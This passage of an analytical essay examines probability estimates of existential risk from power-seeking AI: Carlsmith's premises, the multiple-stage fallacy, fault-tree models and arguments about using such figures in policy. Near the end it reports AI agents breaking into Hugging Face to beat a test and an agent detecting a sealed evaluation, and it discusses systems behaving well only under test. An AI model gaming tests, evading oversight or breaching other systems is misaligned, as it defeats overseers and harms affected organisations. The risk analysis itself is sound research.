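| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel never differ by more than a factor of five on a single premise, but multiplying all six of their estimates gives 44 percent for Kokotajlo and 0.4 percent for Garfinkel. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was higher than this product because he suspected that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low. Thorstad's estimate is more than 200,000 times lower than the original 5 percent, and most of the difference comes from premises 3 and 5. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all,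 and he doubted that humanity could lose power permanently.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems. If he is right, the theorems give no reason to assign premise 3 a higher probability. But that wouldn't show that the premise has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, so he needs other grounds for a number that low.

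The highest of the twelve estimates, above 77 percent, came from Nate Soares of MIRI. The median is just under 3 percent. The mean is about 17 percent, mostly because of the estimates from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland. The mean would be the better guide for someone who trusted all twelve equally, but the reviewers were not chosen to represent experts in general. Similarly, Carlsmith said that he talked about AI mostly with people who already worried about it, and that he found it difficult to correct for their influence.

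### Does multiplying stages give the wrong answer?

Soares thought the 5 percent figure came largely from the form of the argument. This is the multiple-stage fallacy that Righetti warned his reviewers about. Soares's colleague Yudkowsky had named it in 2016, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he would have to survive six stages and had about a 50 percent chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

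Yudkowsky sees three errors behind such forecasts. People underestimate how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened, so their probabilities for later stages are not truly conditional on the earlier ones. They forget that other routes may lead to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities for each stage, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

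Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, expresses the third error as a formula. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will arrive at an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six stages and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's published 5 percent lies between the two. Soares's own quick answers multiplied to 77 percent for a three-stage version and 69 percent for the six-stage version.

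The charge is hard to test against Carlsmith's numbers. His appendix has a three-stage version with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. If he had been picking middling numbers, fewer stages should have given a higher answer. But he had worked with the six premises for a long time and tried to keep his probabilities consistent, so the similar result is only weak evidence in his favour.

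A failure to condition could explain only part of the disagreement. Suppose premises 4 and 5 both depend on how well governments and companies respond to early failures. If they respond badly, the two probabilities are 95 and 70 percent, and if they respond well, 35 and 10 percent. If the two responses are equally likely, the averages are the 65 and 40 percent in the table. But the chance that both premises hold is (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.10) ÷ 2, or 35 percent, compared with 26 percent from multiplying the averages. The total would rise from 5.1 to 6.9 percent. Even if all six figures were unconditional averages and the premises were as strongly correlated as possible, the total could not exceed 40 percent, the lowest of the six. Anyone who puts the total at 77 percent must therefore disagree about the premises themselves.

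Carlsmith knew about the objection when he wrote the report, and he answered it further in his replies to Soares. He notes that some events do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. A forecaster has to judge how many separate requirements an event has and divide it into that many stages. If one hidden factor drives several stages, it should become a separate premise. For Trump, that premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. Using too few stages is also risky, because a single overall guess can hide how much has to go wrong.

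Others have defended the method too. Jeff Kaufman multiplied about thirty probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Yudkowsky called the calculation an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had looked for other routes and found none nearly as likely. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that stages matter in elections as well. A forecaster who ignored them would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who led briefly and then faded. Trump's victory alone doesn't show that the 2 percent forecast was wrong, because events that unlikely sometimes happen. The later market prices are better evidence that Silver's stages were linked.

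Listing many routes to disaster can make it look almost certain, the opposite of the error in which a long chain of steps makes it look almost impossible. If an analyst lists twenty independent routes and gives each a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. If the true figure for each is 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one is under 10 percent. People find it hard to tell 5 percent from 0.5 percent without data, and they may count the same route several times under different names.

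Soares shows that an estimate can depend on whether the model lists conditions for survival or for catastrophe. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. The same person might give middling probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises, which together lead to catastrophe, and get a 98 percent chance of survival. Someone whose answers differ this much hasn't yet formed an opinion about the overall chance of survival, and should look for the premises that conflict before quoting either figure.

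### A fault tree and a network

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum combined several routes to disaster in one fault tree, a diagram like those used for nuclear reactors, in their 2017 paper *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis*. The event at the top of the tree is a catastrophe caused by an AI system that has repeatedly improved itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. They took the causes from the existing literature and marked where people could intervene, for instance by confining the system.

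A fault tree can represent alternative routes to failure, which a single chain of premises leaves out. In an invented example, a dangerous system has a 3 percent chance of escaping during testing and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster after release. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is about 8 percent. Better confinement would remove at most the risk of escape during testing.

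Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the tree, which they offered as a foundation for later estimates. In another paper that year, they and Roman Yampolskiy used a related model to represent a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two disagreed about whether people could judge an AI system's values, whether people could give it good ones, and whether it might develop good ones by itself. In an initial calculation, these disagreements had a large effect on the risk. The numbers were the modellers' attempt to represent the two men's views and were not based on records of failures.

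In 2022, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project published a larger model, a software network that links hypotheses about how people might develop advanced AI, how suddenly its abilities might grow, whether training might produce unintended goals, and whether safety research would help. Carlsmith combines most of these questions into premises 1 and 3. A reader who doubts that abilities will grow suddenly can use the network to trace which later conclusions depend on that hypothesis.

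MTAIR's software accepts probabilities, but the project's report gives no overall estimate of the risk. Such a large network needs many conditional probabilities, and MTAIR would have had to ask experts for almost all of them, whereas SaferAI could fill in parts of its networks from records of ransomware attacks. Experts would also need to agree on what a hypothesis such as "sudden growth" means before anyone could combine their answers. The diagrams help locate disagreements, but Carlsmith's cruder list is so far more useful to a reader who wants a number.

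In a 2025 study, the RAND Corporation tried to rule out ways AI could cause human extinction. According to an essay in Breakthrough Journal, RAND excluded nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, even though such a war could kill billions. RAND considered extinction through secretly produced greenhouse gases plausible. One objection in the essay is that an AI system that could secretly take over factories to make these gases might also be able to make warheads. Another is that extinction is the wrong standard, since a disaster that kills hundreds of millions is worth preventing whether or not anyone survives.

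### What has happened since 2021

The first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did. Hacking is one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, and GPT-6.2 Astra has succeeded on AISI's hardest cyber range. That doesn't prove that it is better than the best human hackers, but 2070 is still more than forty years away. Developers already sell agents that plan and carry out tasks, which is good evidence of an incentive to build them. If both premises were certain, Carlsmith's other four probabilities would multiply to 9.9 percent. Faster progress might also change those four probabilities by leaving less time to prepare. Soares said that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

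*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and separately lists another precondition, that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The agent that worked out AISI's name from inside a sealed test is some evidence for this. The precondition matters for premise 3 because a system that can recognise a test could behave well until release.

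The break-in at Hugging Face bears on premises 3 and 4, but people disagree about how much. According to Breakthrough Journal, there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It attributes the break-in to training that rewarded undetected cheating, and to OpenAI then giving the agents impossible tasks, a huge computing budget and a badly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. This account is plausible, but it doesn't count against Carlsmith's argument, because Carlsmith never mentions volition or consciousness in it. Premise 3 is about systems that learn unintended behaviour because developers reward what they can measure.

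The essay's point about test conditions is stronger. The essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4 concern how deployed systems behave. The 2026 incidents also caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage. Someone who started at 40 percent for premise 3 has reason to raise that estimate, but the incidents provide much less evidence about premise 5.

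Soares predicted that society would waste any warning about AI, as he thinks it wasted the warning from Covid-19. The pandemic cost about $10 trillion, and governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith answered that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had strong effects on policy. Soares also doubted that there would be many large warnings, because he thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith thought this argument had some merit and was considering a higher probability for premise 5.

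The same evidence may change one person's estimate of AI risk but not another's. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who weren't, and asked which future events would change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group would learn most from progress in making AI systems follow human intentions. The sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Neither group would learn much from near-term economic effects. The incidents of 2026 are therefore closer to the evidence that would change the sceptics' minds, provided they accept that agents breaking into another company to beat a test were seeking power.

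### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that companies and researchers may find the estimates useful. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to those who disagree, and that no existing estimate can provide that justification. They reissued the essay in October 2026 and judged the latest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

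They know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to count similar cases, but they consider human extinction through AI too unlike anything in the past for that. They think animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. This is an extreme form of the reference class problem and a good reason to distrust any single figure from Freitas-Groff's table.

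The second way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond, and Carlsmith's model doesn't provide one. It combines six probabilities correctly, but each is his own judgement.

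The third way to estimate the risk is by judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave a 12 percent chance or more of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

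Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions shouldn't give forecasters authority on rare risks, because no record could reveal whether someone exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who gives it unless it is below 1 percent, and then says 1 percent. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent confident that the first forecaster would score higher.

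This figure holds only if the two forecast different events, so that luck obscures the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. If every question concerns an event less than 1 percent likely, about 1,000 are enough. Exaggeration of rare risks can therefore be detected in principle. Their other objection still holds, because someone who forecasts rare floods or coups well may have no special insight into AI.

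### Why estimates differ by orders of magnitude

The wording of a question can affect a risk estimate more than anything the respondent knows about AI. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey described by titotal, college graduates gave a median 2 percent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to complete "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred. People may lean towards numbers above 1 when they answer in percentages, and may think of lotteries when they answer in odds.

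Most questions have a limited range of plausible answers, which prevents errors as large as a factor of a million. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion. But a probability can be one in a trillion or lower, so someone estimating it can be off by a factor of a million without noticing.

People who know little about a subject can also overestimate its risks out of modesty. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years at 5 percent, because 1 percent would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

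Real data may not help much. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and the number of deaths follows a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in fifty years. But the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, and this estimate extends it over another seven, so a slight bend in the curve would change the answer a thousandfold. Estimates vary even more when they multiply the probabilities of several uncertain stages. People also copy each other, so a famous researcher's guess of 5 percent can become the moderate position just because everyone has heard it.

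titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That is fair for a bare number from a survey. The experiment with odds tested members of the public who had probably thought little about the subject, though, and it doesn't show how far someone who had written out and defended six premises would move. Carlsmith gave all his estimates as percentages, so the effect could be present in his work too.

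### Deciding without a reliable number

Defenders of forecasting reply that giving numbers reveals disagreements that vague words hide, as they did among Sherman Kent's analysts. Suppose a worried official puts the risk at 10 percent and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent. The official sees an 80 percent chance that an AI agent will cause a billion dollars of damage next year without anyone having told it to, and would raise the risk estimate to 11 percent if that happened. The sceptic sees a 1 percent chance of such damage and would then raise the estimate to 5 percent. To be consistent, the official must drop to 6 percent if the damage doesn't happen, so one of them will have to change their estimate noticeably within a year.

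Narayanan and Kapoor would accept part of this. They support forecasts of nearer events such as economic effects, and Narayanan advises the institute that runs the LEAP survey. Carlsmith's first two premises are events of this kind, and so is the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth. Whether humanity could then recover is much harder to check in advance.

A second reply is that governments can't avoid acting on some probability. Suppose inspections of AI developers would cost $1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. They are worth the money if the chance without them is above 1 in 1,000. A government that rejects them because of their cost is acting as if the chance were lower. It might instead have other reasons, such as believing that inspectors would find nothing or that the state has no right to intervene, so a refusal doesn't always reveal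 an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving an estimate themselves when they say a 15 percent risk is about a thousand times too high for anyone who believes it to count as an optimist, which puts their own boundary for optimism near 1 in 7,000.

The third reply is the most damaging to the essay's policy conclusions. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and say that these would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a claim about an unprecedented event, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. They examine only the reasons for thinking estimates too high because, in their view, people who want to restrict freedom must prove their case. Others would put the burden of proof on the companies that create the risk, just as drug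 regulators make manufacturers show that a medicine is safe. The unreliability of the estimates doesn't settle who should bear that burden.

Policymakers could still use rough estimates where a decision doesn't depend on the exact figure. Suppose a ban on training larger models would cost $1 trillion a year and halve the same yearly chance of catastrophe. The ban would be worth the cost only if that chance were above 20 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5 percent and someone who puts it at 5 percent should both support the inspections and oppose the ban, if they accept the assumed costs and benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, but a government can't apply that advice without deciding how wide the range is.

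An official also needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability doesn't show. Most estimates don't make clear what they assume people will do in the meantime. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing a risk about as much as they do now, and suspect that this usually makes the estimates too high. With AI, it is hard even to define a case in which nobody works on safety, because companies need their products to do what customers want. A causal model at least shows where a policy would act. In Carlsmith's model, release rules that lowered the probability of premise 4 from 65 to 50 percent would cut the total risk from 5.1 to 4.0 percent. Emergency plans that lowered the probability of premise 5 from 40 to 25 percent would cut the total from 5.1 to 3.2 percent.
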